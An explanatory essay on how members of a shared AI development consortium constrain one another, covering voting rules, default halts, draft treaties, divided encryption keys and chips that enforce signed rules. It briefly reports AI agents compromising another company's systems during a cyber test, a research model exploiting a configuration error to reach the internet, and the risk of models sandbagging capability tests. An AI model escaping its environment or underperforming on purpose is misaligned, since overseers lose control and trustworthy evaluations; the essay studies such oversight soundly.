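# Constraints on unilateral action by members of a shared AI development consortium

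## What members of an AI consortium can no longer decide alone

An AI consortium is a group of states or companies that develop artificial intelligence jointly, or that accept common binding rules on how each of them develops it. Members give up some freedom to act alone. A company outside a consortium can start, stop, and restart training a model without outside approval. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the company paused part of its most advanced training for two weeks, held some larger runs back for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August. A consortium member in the same position would have to ask the others. The consortium's rules determine how many members must agree and how the computers are used until they decide.

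A consent requirement can restrain a reckless member, but it can also keep a member who has seen an alarming test result from stopping.

### Joint projects, partnerships, and rivals under common rules

In a joint project the members pool money, chips and staff to build one model. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an extreme version, in which a single, highly secure facility would be the only place in the world allowed to train advanced AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of the work people do.) Member states would require cloud-computing providers on their territory to block outside training runs above a set size. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a looser design, "Intelsat for AGI", in which a group of states would hire companies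 to build the model. Under either design the members share one model and one training run, which continues or stops for all of them.

In a two-firm partnership, one firm develops the model, the other usually provides money or computing power, and both must approve certain steps. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, once had a joint board for approving releases. If each partner has one vote, the choice of voting rule hardly matters, because even a simple majority requires both votes and either partner can therefore block a decision.

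Rivals that follow common rules keep their own models, data centres and customers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described how this might work between states. Each country would regulate its own developers, and an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would harmonise and monitor the national regimes. Belfield also included a US-led joint project among allies, so a country could take part in both the agency and the project.

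The closest current example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed in late September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company agreed to monitor its own models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the whole process. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord creates no common auditor or single testing method, though the companies are to meet regularly to work out standards. The accord fits the definition of a consortium only loosely because it is voluntary and the signatories cannot enforce its commitments against one another.

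### Scaling, release and deployment

A scaling decision is a decision to start, enlarge, pause or resume a training run. OpenAI made several after a cybersecurity test in July, during which its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It paused certain training for two weeks while it isolated its networks and expanded its monitoring, then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It delayed larger reinforcement learning runs until it had set higher safety and security requirements for them. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some small experimental runs. To follow the same sequence, a consortium would have to vote at each of these points or delegate the decisions in advance.

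The limits on scaling need revision too. In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues suggested blocking training runs outside the consortium that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations (FLOP). The treaty text that Forethought drafted in 2026 requires permission only above 10<sup>27</sup>, a thousand times as much. Under both proposals the thresholds are expected to change again, so members must jointly decide where to set the limits as well as how to apply them.

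A deployment decision puts a model to use, either inside the consortium or as a service to others. When OpenAI announced its upcoming model, Astra, it restricted the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to give wider access later to people defending computer systems. Companies usually call this a "release", but deployment is worth distinguishing from release because customers of such a service send requests to a model that stays on someone else's machines.

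Releasing a model, in the stricter sense, means giving its weights to people outside the consortium. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. Forethought's draft treaty lists "when to deploy a model" and "when to release the weights of a model" as separate items, each needing two thirds of the votes. They are separate because an operator can quickly restrict or shut down a service, but a later vote cannot undo a mistaken release of weights once others have copied them. Hausenloy and colleagues would also vet research findings before sharing them, even with scientists from member states, because a technique that gets the same ability out of a smaller model could make the largest models much stronger.

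A member can act unilaterally on any of these decisions, meaning without the consent that the rules require. It can go ahead, for instance by starting a run that the others have not approved or by passing the weights to a company at home. It can stop work by cutting the power to machines on its own soil. It can also leave, perhaps with staff, chips or a copy of the model. The threat of leaving tends to underlie arguments about the other two, because a member that can rebuild the project alone has influence beyond its formal votes.

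### Votes, vetoes and the default

Under unanimity, which NATO uses, every member must agree before the group can act, so any member can veto a decision. A majority rule requires more than half the votes, and a supermajority rule requires some larger share, such as the two thirds the World Health Organization needs to set its budget. Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others, usually based on what they contribute. In ITER, the international fusion project, the European Union has 45% of the votes, compared with 10% for any other member.

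A member can also have a veto because of its share of the votes. The International Monetary Fund requires 85% of its weighted votes to amend its articles, so any member with more than 15% can block an amendment. Only the United States has that many. The UN Security Council gives its five permanent members vetoes directly, and also requires nine votes out of fifteen.

These examples come from Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a self-described rough note that a non-specialist wrote in about twenty hours, basing much of it on conversations with language models. It is adequate for illustrating the terms, but claims about what the rules cause need firmer support.

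The overview quotes a useful account of the trade-off by Posner and Sykes (2014). As the required share of votes rises, "decision costs" rise because more states must agree, and "exploitation costs" fall because fewer states risk ending up on the losing side. This account works well enough for a body that meets to do something new, but a training run may already be under way while the body meets.

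That is why the default, meaning what happens until the members agree, matters so much. If the run cannot proceed until every member consents, the most cautious member can block it alone. If the run continues until every member consents to a halt, the same voting rule lets the least worried member keep it going by declining to agree.

On paper, most proposals make "stopped" the default. Hausenloy and colleagues would prohibit training runs above their upper threshold by default, and the facility they propose would stop building and wait for new evidence if it could not prove its models safe. Belfield envisaged regulators who approve large runs beforehand, and argued that a run should not happen unless they are satisfied that the risk is low. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would limit AI development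 worldwide, requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions of its governing council. If the council cannot agree, whatever was already in place remains, which is reassuring if the existing limits are strict but much less so if they are no longer enough to contain a new danger.

Once the members approve a training run, the default changes from "stopped" to "running" unless the permission expires at a fixed point. A member that could have prevented the run may then be unable to end it. Hausenloy and colleagues want methods in place to abort training at signs of dangerous capability. This would help, but somebody would still have to judge whether a given test result is such a sign.

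### Minimum rules and uniform rules

Under a minimum rule, members may be more cautious than the rule requires but not less. The White House accord is moving toward such a rule. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December 2026 the signatories committed to having "minimum internal standards" for their controls by 31 January 2027. A company under a minimum rule can test for longer than its rivals, or stop training altogether, without anyone's permission. One signatory, OpenAI, had its most advanced training paused on the day of the signing. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company stopped the training after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and resumed it on 1 October.

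A uniform rule allows no departure in either direction. Suppose five states agree to deploy a shared model on the same day with the same safeguards, or to keep a fixed number of chips on a joint run until it finishes. A member that finds the safeguards too weak is then as bound as one that finds them excessive. Only a uniform rule prevents a member from being more careful than the rest. There are still respectable reasons to want one. A member that withdraws its chips halfway can ruin a run that the others have paid for, and a member can cite safety when it really wants better terms.

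The type of arrangement goes a long way towards deciding which rule applies. Rivals with separate models can live under a floor. In a joint project the rule on scaling is uniform whether or not anyone wrote it that way, since a member cannot train the shared model more slowly than its partners do. (Deployment is different: a state could still keep the finished model out of its own ministries.)

A floor lets a company be more careful than the minimum, but it doesn't protect the company from the customers it may lose by being careful alone. To address this, proposals in 2026 called for a pacing agreement, in which AI developers would commit to slowing the growth of capabilities together. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that these proposals have already led to an antitrust suit against four companies.

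### Five members and one model

Suppose five members share one model, with one vote each. Partway through training, a test shows a dangerous capability, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected software. One member wants to stop. The other four have seen the same result but are not convinced, perhaps because they distrust the test, think closer monitoring is enough, or fear a competitor outside the consortium.

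How many allies the worried member needs depends on the voting rule and on the default together:

| Rule | Votes needed to change the default | Allies needed to stop a run that continues by default | Allies needed to keep a run stopped that stops by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 3 of 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Two-thirds supermajority | 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Unanimity | 5 of 5 | 4 | 0 |

Under a majority rule, the number of votes a member needs doesn't depend on the default, meaning what the machines do until the members reach a decision. Under unanimity it does. A member who wants the machines stopped needs everyone else's agreement if they run by default, but can keep them stopped alone if they are off by default. Whether a strict voting rule is safer therefore depends on the default.

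A halt right changes the middle part of the table by letting one member stop the run without the others' consent. How long the run stays stopped depends on how many votes a restart needs. If it needs unanimity, the member that stopped the run can keep it stopped indefinitely, but if a majority is enough, the halt may last only until the five members can meet.

The disagreement in the example could arise in good faith. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reported that tests over the previous few days and expert assessments had led the company to conclude that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as "preliminary". The firm finding came on 1 September, 25 days after the first warning.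 For most of August, the people deciding whether to hold back training had only a suspicion, and five governments with the same suspicion could easily have disagreed about what to do.

OpenAI did not have to persuade four others, though. No consortium of states has yet built a frontier model (one among the most capable of its time) under rules like these, so there is no record of a vote on whether to stop one. Forethought's proposal is a work in progress, and its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether a worldwide moratorium is politically feasible.

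The remaining evidence is indirect. Draft agreements show what designers intend, and technical locks show what hardware or encryption could enforce. Formal models identify when requiring consent prevents errors and when it causes delay, while experiments and statistics measure how groups behave under different voting rules. Older treaties and joint ventures also provide evidence. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* describes one of them, the satellite organisation Intelsat, whose members had votes in proportion to their use of the system. Unlike a satellite, however, an AI system can gain unexpected abilities while it is being built. The AI companies' own record, as partners and as rivals, is closer to the five members' problem, but OpenAI was deciding for itself when it stopped training in 2026.

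## Draft agreements for joint AI development: who may change the rules

No group of states has adopted any of the written designs for joint AI development. Researchers wrote them, and most leave out clauses that negotiators would fight over. Two are detailed enough to examine closely. Forethought, a research group, attached a plain-English treaty to its "Intelsat for AGI" plan in January 2026. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. Forethought wants a coalition to build advanced AI together, while MIRI wants to halt all progress towards superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task) until the risks are under control. Either arrangement would need rules on who may start a training run and who may change the limits quickly.

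### Starting and stopping a training run

Intelsat for AGI would have nine founding members. Five of them (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are home to essential parts of the chip industry. Each member would buy equity in the project and get votes in proportion to it. The US would hold 52%. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the US could pass or block them alone.

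Whether to start, enlarge or pause a training run appears to be one of these ordinary decisions, since it is not on Forethought's list of major decisions, which must meet a higher bar. That list includes choosing the company that develops the model, limiting what values developers may give it, deploying it, releasing its weights, and amending the treaty.

One clause in the draft requires development to follow a "responsible scaling policy" that members adopt by two thirds of the votes. Several AI companies have policies of this kind, which set out the safeguards a developer needs before it trains or uses a more capable model. If the members' policy named the exact test and the score at which training stops, the supermajority would in effect have decided in advance when to stop. Under a vaguer policy, someone would have to judge whether a worrying result is reason to stop, and the draft does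 not class that judgement as a major decision.

If Japan saw an alarming test result halfway through a training run and every member except the US agreed with it, they would have 48% of the votes and could not order a halt. The US could order one immediately on its own. The other members' only recourse would be the kill switches in the data centres, which Forethought's proposal would make accessible to the leadership of every founding member.

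Belfield reaches much the same result more openly. In the allied project he describes, the US government is the main decision-maker. It notifies or consults allies and companies but gives them no formal decision-making rights, so allies that object can only complain or leave. He considers consensus, one vote per state, and votes weighted by contribution, but sets them aside because they could cause gridlock or let the US be outvoted.

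Belfield borrows the idea of staged funding from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose members have paid for a series of ever larger accelerators one machine at a time. Other proposals are called "CERN for AI", and staged funding is the part of that comparison most relevant to scaling. In Belfield's version, the partners would decide every one to two years whether to buy the next generation of chips and train the next model. An ally with doubts could refuse to pay for the next stage, which would give it some influence over how far the project scales but wouldn't help if a bad test result arrived in the middle of a training run.

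Hausenloy and colleagues propose a single worldwide facility that would move on to more capable models only after proving the existing ones safe. They give no voting rule and rely on this standard of proof instead, but they don't say who would accept or reject the proof. Five governments that disagree about a test result would also disagree about a safety proof.

MIRI's approach is to give two governments a separate veto over individual runs. Its draft sorts training runs by how many FLOP they use:

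- Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a developer needs no permission. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to do this much.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, a developer needs approval and works under monitoring.
- Above 10<sup>24</sup>, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars. For further training of models that already exist, the ban starts lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>.

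The ban is strict enough that it would cover training runs of a size companies have already carried out, such as the one for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. In the middle band, the developer must submit all its code and data and an estimate of the computing power it will use. Inspectors from the US and from China, physically present at the data centre, must then each approve the run in writing before it starts, and either can refuse or demand changes. They work alongside an international technical body, which approves a set of small adjustments in advance so that the developer doesn't need separate approval for each one.

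Under this rule, the machines stay off until both governments approve, so either government can block a run in the middle band on its own. In Intelsat for AGI, only the US could do this by voting.

### Counting the votes on deployment and release

To constrain the US, Forethought requires two thirds of the votes for the decisions it considers most important. How much this constrains the US depends on who buys the equity.

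The US holds 52 of the 100 points, and the other eight founders hold 15 between them. Another 10 go to countries "in good standing", including non-members that agree not to train the most advanced models themselves. The remaining 23 are for sale in stages to later members, including companies. If every point carries a vote, a major decision needs 66.7 points, so the US needs 14.7 from other holders. The other eight founders together have just enough. Forethought doesn't say how they divide their 15 points, but with equal shares of about 1.9 each, a single dissenter would leave the US needing votes from elsewhere. The US can block any major decision alone, while the other holders can block one only if those with more than 33.3 of their 48 points refuse, which is roughly seven in ten of the votes outside the US.

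But companies and individuals who buy equity get a share of the profits but no votes. If they bought all 23 points on sale, the US would hold 52 of the remaining 77 voting points, or 67.5%. It could then deploy a model, release its weights or amend the treaty without any other votes. It would reach the required two thirds once buyers held 22 points, because 52 is exactly two thirds of 78. The US might even have this power from the start, since the 23 points begin unsold and unsold shares presumably don't vote.

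It is also unclear whether the 10 points for countries in good standing carry votes. Forethought's general rule that votes follow equity suggests that they do. However, Forethought also lists influence over decisions as something members get *in addition to* the benefits of non-members in good standing, which suggests that a non-member's points don't.

| Equity that carries no vote | Voting points left | US share of votes | Points the US needs from others for two thirds |
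|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| The 10 points for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| The 23 points on sale | 77 | 67.5% | 0 |
| Both | 67 | 77.6% | 0 |

If the 10 points carry no votes, companies would need to buy only 12 of the 23 points on sale for the US to reach two thirds alone.

The main text of the proposal has a second condition that would prevent this. Besides two thirds of the votes, a major decision needs the agreement of at least two thirds of the founding members. With nine founders that means six, so the US would have to persuade five others, and any four founders could block a deployment however little equity they had. But the draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the vote share.

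Forethought presents the appendix as a fuller version of the same proposal, so the draft treaty probably omits the founders' condition by oversight, and the condition still applies. If the treaty is instead read literally, whether its two-thirds vote restrains the US depends on who buys the shares. A third possibility is that the founders' consent would be enforced technically. Under the main text's proposal, the model's weights would be encrypted and split among the founders, so that two thirds of them must agree before anyone can unlock the model. If this worked, the founders would have a practical say even without a vote, but the draft treaty omits this safeguard too. Anyone adapting the draft for real use should first restore the founders' condition, because the two-thirds vote can't be relied on to restrain the US without it.

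The wording also leaves unclear whether withdrawing a model is a major decision, as "when to deploy a model" is. If it is, a flawed model could stay in use while its critics seek two thirds of the votes. If it's an ordinary decision, the US could withdraw the model immediately, but could also keep it running over everyone else's objections.

### Changing a limit

Forethought's draft treaty caps unapproved training outside the project at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and a note beside the number leaves later changes "up to Intelsat for AGI". If changing the cap counts as amending the treaty, it takes two thirds of the votes. The more natural reading seems to be that the organisation can change the cap as routine business, in which case the US alone could raise or lower it for companies in all the other member states.

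Hausenloy and colleagues want their limit to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less computing power, but they don't set out a procedure for changing it. MIRI's draft says the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would after one year allow a model that used to need 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and after two years one that used to need 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. If the members can't agree on a new limit, the old one therefore becomes less restrictive every year. MIRI's draft tries to slow this down by restricting research into better algorithms, but a ban on research is hard to verify, and algorithms sometimes improve suddenly. According to one estimate cited in the draft, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut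 the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2 at once, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

MIRI's draft has a fast procedure for changing rules and a slow one. The Executive Council, which at first consists only of the US and China, decides policy by consensus. A technical body does the daily work under a Director-General, whom the Council appoints for four years and can recall. Under the fast procedure, which covers technical rules, the Director-General normally proposes a change and either Council member can veto it. The slow procedure covers changes to the agreement's basic purposes or governance, and requires consensus on the Council. The other signatories may suggest amendments but don't vote on them, even though the amendments bind them too.

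In urgent cases, the Director-General can act without prior approval to change the limits on training, the number of chips anyone may keep outside monitored sites, and the boundaries of forbidden research. Suppose someone discovers a training method that achieves with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP what previously took 10<sup>25</sup>. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can lower the ban's threshold to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP that same day without asking either government. The new limit expires after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and each Council member has a veto.

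On day 31, then, the old limit returns if either government refuses to extend the stricter one or does nothing, even if the other government and the entire technical staff think the old limit is dangerous. A government that dislikes the stricter limit therefore doesn't need to make a case against it.

The drafters could instead have kept an emergency limit in force until the Council votes to lift it. They say they prefer careful review partly because overzealous officials might impose misguided restrictions for little benefit. That worry is fair, since the Director-General can change the law for the whole world overnight. But letting a limit lapse too early is the harder mistake to undo, because somebody may train the model it was meant to prevent, whereas a limit that is too strict for a few extra months loses some companies time and money.

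Some details of the emergency power remain unclear. Council members have a general veto over the technical body's decisions, which suggests that either of them could cancel an emergency limit on its first day. But the thirty-day clause seems to protect the limit for a month. No rule addresses whether the Director-General could issue the same limit again on day 31. The power also isn't expressly confined to making rules stricter, although it would be hard to argue that failing to raise a limit poses a security risk.

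### What happens when a test goes wrong

Under a separate clause in MIRI's draft agreement, the technical body can order a pause to a training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour. The order does not expire after thirty days but lasts until the body considers the runs safe. On a plain reading, though, the general veto also applies here, so either the US or China could overrule the pause and let training continue.

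The veto therefore protects the more cautious government before a run begins, because its inspector can refuse to sign, but it protects the less cautious one once the technical body has tried to stop a run already under way. The drafters could fix this by exempting pause orders from the veto, or by requiring both governments to agree before a pause ends.

Forethought's design has no emergency procedure. It may not need one when the US wants to stop development, because the US has a majority on ordinary decisions. Belfield's allied project works the same way. Both designs allow a very fast halt as long as the US government is worried about the danger.

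MIRI's draft also sets deadlines for responding to suspicions about another country. A government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council calls for a surprise inspection, the country concerned has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But the Council can call for one only by consensus, so the US and China can each block an inspection of their own sites. Each would rely on its own intelligence agencies to watch the other.

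If that fails, the draft permits drastic unilateral action. Any member with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence in breach of the rules may take "protective actions", from sabotage by hacking to seizing chips or bombing a data centre. Except in emergencies, it should first try milder measures such as sanctions. The member doesn't need the Council's prior permission or any foreign signatures, although the draft requires two foreign signatures to train a medium-sized model. The Council reviews the action afterwards. The drafters hope that the short deadlines will persuade countries to wait for a ruling, but they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own security.

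### Leaving

A member that can't get its way may threaten to leave. The designs also differ in how much a member gains by leaving.

Under MIRI's draft, a country gains very little by withdrawing, because it loses its say in the rules but is not freed from their main prohibition. It may withdraw if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk, and must give twelve months' notice. (The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a similar clause, requires 90 days.) During those months it has to hand over or disable the advanced equipment in its chip factories and every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. After leaving, it remains a legitimate target for protective actions if it tries to build superintelligence.

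A government that had decided to leave might not spend its last year dismantling its own data centres. The drafters cite North Korea as a precedent, since it withdrew from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They suggest that countries worried about this could add hardware that lets others switch off a departing member's chips.

Forethought's draft treaty has no exit clause, but a country that left would presumably fall under its rules for non-members. To stay in good standing, the country would have to keep below the same 10<sup>27</sup> limit unless the project let it exceed that. If it lost good standing, it would be cut off from AI-related trade. It takes two thirds of the votes to decide whether a non-member is in good standing, but the draft doesn't specify how the project would treat the country until that vote succeeds.

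Some members would still have a lot of leverage. Forethought suggests that the semiconductor countries could bring the US into the project by threatening to withhold chips or chipmaking machines. They could make the same threat as members, for instance to get a vote postponed, which New Zealand could not do. Influence over a pause might then depend more on a member's role in the chip supply chain than on its share of the votes, and the two-thirds rule would matter mainly to members with no other leverage.

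Belfield sees the partners' ability to leave as the main safeguard. He argues that the US would have to run the project in a way most of them could accept, since they could otherwise withdraw their money, talent and chips. This seems right over several years but less convincing over several days, because the computing clusters would be on American soil under American security. A partner that quit over a dangerous test would not stop the run and would lose its place in discussions about it.

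### Speed, and who ends up in charge

The usual complaint about joint projects is that committees are slow. In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought accepts that a joint project would probably be more bureaucratic than an American one, and that this could let competitors catch up or, worse, lead to incompetent handling of a dangerous system. It responds that other countries need real influence over only a small number of decisions, and that the US would "call the shots day to day".

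Members would agree not to train frontier models for AI research outside the project, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. The resulting lead over competitors is supposed to give the project time to slow down at dangerous moments. Forethought sees great value in being able to stop, even for a few months. The plan would also bring advanced AI sooner, but Forethought accepts this in exchange for more control over when to stop and start. That trade-off looks good only if whoever has the power to stop will use it, and for training runs one government holds that power.

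So the answer to the complaint about bureaucracy strengthens another complaint, that the project would be international in name only. Forethought replies that the likely alternative is American dominance anyway, and that a US with partners who can block some decisions is better than one without. This argument holds reasonably well for deployment, at least if the founders' condition survives, but it is weaker for training because a model can do harm before anyone votes on deploying it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

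MIRI keeps its Council small for a similar reason. The fewer governments that must agree to a change, the faster the agreement can adapt, and the US and China are the two whose participation matters most. The Council may admit other powerful states later, but each would add another veto. The drafters would rather set the limits low from the start than let governments carry on and pause when danger appears, because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous ability. If the Council then deadlocked, a strict rule would stay in place, at least until better algorithms weakened it.

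Another response to the speed problem is to do without a new international body. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving development to one or more companies and letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. Bostrom argues that treaties take years to negotiate, that international organisations are often slow, and that none runs a frontier AI project today. Property and company law already exist, and powerful people have an interest in defending them. In *Preamble for LessWrong*, an introduction to the paper, he calls his model "basically the status quo" and says he doesn't hold it with very high conviction.

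Under this model the company decides what to train and sell. The government of the country where it is legally based, most likely the US, can block a product or shut down development of more advanced models until the company meets its safety standards. Foreign governments can buy votes, though not necessarily many. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of share, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and the last class might go to "key parties". If 99% of the shares carried 1 vote and 1% carried 1,000, the owners of that 1% would have about 91% of the votes.

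Unequal share classes would weaken one of Bostrom's arguments. He compares his model with a purely American project using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality on which 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has everything. He gets about 0.96 for the American project, in which 95.8% of humanity has no stake, and estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the ownership of shares worldwide. But the estimate for shares measures only ownership, and control could be far more concentrated if share classes were unequal. The comparison is also with a national project, so it doesn't show that investors would have more say than the members of a joint one.

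Bostrom is more persuasive when he argues that if AI abilities grow very quickly, writing regulations will take too long, and competent people will have to use their own judgement, as commanders do in a military campaign. He suggests placing government representatives inside the company or setting up a board to watch it continuously. A joint project could similarly let a few officials from different member states pause a run immediately and hold the vote afterwards.

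He also admits that when several companies compete, one may sell a harmful product that another holds back. Forethought's main argument for a joint project over regulated companies is that a monopoly would reduce this competitive pressure. A foreign government that disliked what the companies were doing could regulate their products at home, put diplomatic pressure on the US, or sell its shares. It could sue in an American court if the companies had a legal duty to benefit the public. As a last resort, it could seize any of their data centres on its territory.

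## Technical locks that require several members' consent

A vote restrains a member only if the member obeys it. Under Intelsat for AGI, the US would host half of the project's computing power, so it could deploy the model even if it lost the vote on deployment. To prevent this, Forethought's proposal would split the model's weights among members and use shared kill switches. Other researchers want to build the voting rule into the chips.

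### Dividing a key

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key, a long secret number, can read it. If all nine founders had a copy of the key, any one of them could take the model. If they cut the key into nine pieces instead, losing one piece would make the model permanently unreadable. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, avoids both problems. It turns the key into n shares, any k of which can rebuild it, while k − 1 shares reveal nothing about it.

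The method works because two points determine a line, three points determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a curve of degree k − 1. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three members should be able to rebuild it. Whoever divides the key picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. The members receive the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16.

If the first and third members pool their shares, they can see that y rises by 6 while x rises by 2. The slope is therefore 3, and at x = 0 the line has a height of 10 − 3 = 7, which is the key. The first member alone knows only that the line has a height of 10 at x = 1. Lines through that point can have any height at x = 0, so every key is still possible. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single share doesn't even make some keys likelier than others.)

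For a two-thirds rule among nine founders, k is six and the curve has degree five:

y = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here s is the key and the other coefficients are random. Each founder gets one point on the curve. Any six founders can work out s, but five learn nothing about it, so any four can keep the model locked by withholding their points.

This lock gives each founding country one key share, regardless of equity. The US would hold only one of the nine shares despite having a majority of the votes, and six of the other founders could unlock the model without it. The US would probably ask for more shares. If it held five of 13 shares and the threshold were nine, it would need four partners to unlock the model, and the eight partners together could not unlock it without the US.

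When a key is divided among members, the stored model stays locked by default until enough of them act. A deployment has to wait for six governments to decide, but the key gives them no way to end it later. Chips need the actual weights to run a model, so once the founders have rebuilt the key, whoever operates the machines can copy the decrypted weights. A founder that regrets its consent can't take it back. The key also doesn't protect the weights during training, because they change at every step and the operator's machines work with them in readable form throughout.

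### Splitting the model

Members could keep control of a running model if none of them ever held all of it. Two cryptographic methods allow calculation on numbers that nobody involved can read. Homomorphic encryption works directly on encrypted numbers, while secure multiparty computation has several parties each work on a share. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) ruled out both methods for training large models. They put the extra computation at more than 1,000 times the normal amount for homomorphic encryption and more than 24 times for multiparty computation.

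One proposal is to give each member some of the model's layers. With two members, one runs the data through the first layer and sends the result to the other, who runs the remaining layers, measures the error and sends back the corrections. Neither can train or use the model alone, so either can halt it immediately by no longer sending its output to the other.

A member could get around this lock by retraining the layers it lacks. To measure the difficulty, Martic and colleagues trained several networks, replaced part of each with fresh random numbers, and recorded how much training it took to restore the original performance. They assumed that the attacker had all the training data. Two image-recognition networks needed about 40% of their original training to recover fully, and often much less to recover partly. Networks that played video games were harder to restore, because a damaged network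 no longer reached the game situations it needed to learn from. One of these became much easier to restore when the attacker also had recordings of games played by the original trained network.

Having to spend 40% of the original training cost is weak protection against a government. If a model cost $1 billion to train, a member that left with its part could rebuild the rest for about $400 million. That figure may be too high, because Martic and colleagues tried only a few retraining methods, and a real thief might also have recorded the signals passing between the members. The networks they tested were also tiny by today's standards.

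*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found relatively little work on splitting models among several parties so that they share control. It noted that a similar technique, SplitNN, is designed mainly to keep data private, and that shared control through secure hardware was still hypothetical.

### Chips that check signatures

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the lock into the chips. The design, called flexHEG, encloses each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, the "guarantee processor", which can inspect everything that enters or leaves. This processor enforces rules that might cap the computing power used in training, or allow a large run only if several governments have signed it.

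The guarantee processor could also encrypt a model's weights before they leave the case, so that only approved chips can read them. An operator could then run the model without having a readable copy, which a divided key alone does not allow.

Another possible rule would require tests during training and block further training if the model scored too high. Members would agree in advance when to stop, so they wouldn't need to meet to decide. However, Petrie and colleagues admit that developers could train a model to underperform on the tests, and that preventing this is a very difficult open problem.

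Under k-of-n approval, a chip accepts an update to its rules only if at least k of the n members sign it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets out the procedure. Each member has a private key for signing, and the chip holds the matching public keys. When the chip counts signatures, it ignores duplicates and those from unknown signers.

Different changes can need different numbers of signatures. Rewriting the whole ruleset might take a supermajority, while changing a number within an agreed range might take a smaller majority. A consortium could use the lower threshold to reduce a training limit quickly. Members can also use an update to change the list of approvers or the number of signatures required.

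The chips would apply a signed rule quickly, but the members might still take months to sign it. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a formal model for governing AI agents, separates the slow online process in which authorities sign licences from the fast local checks that chips make on each use. Whoever controls the signing key has the real power, so the model treats the choice of key-holder as a basic assumption about trust.

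### When the rules expire

An operator might simply not install a stricter ruleset. Ordering the chips to stop wouldn't help, because the owner controls what information reaches them and can block that order. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that expires. The chips work only while their licence is current, and each new licence can require a minimum version of the rules.

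The length of the licence limits how fast the members can force a change. Suppose licences last three months and an operator renews on 1 January. If the members agree on a lower training limit on 20 January, the operator can continue under the old limit until the end of March, ten weeks later. Weekly licences would cut the delay to at most seven days, but operators would have to load a new licence every week. This is awkward for data centres that stay off the internet for security, although a one-way data link could deliver licences without letting any data out.

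If a chip's operating rules expire, a deadlock over new ones can also halt its use. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a basic design in which all approvers must sign each new ruleset, and each ruleset lapses after a set period, such as three months. If the approvers can't agree on the next ruleset and nobody extends the old one, the chips lock. A member that wants a halt can therefore refuse to sign and wait. In MIRI's draft agreement, by contrast, the emergency limit expires, so a deadlock brings back the looser rule.

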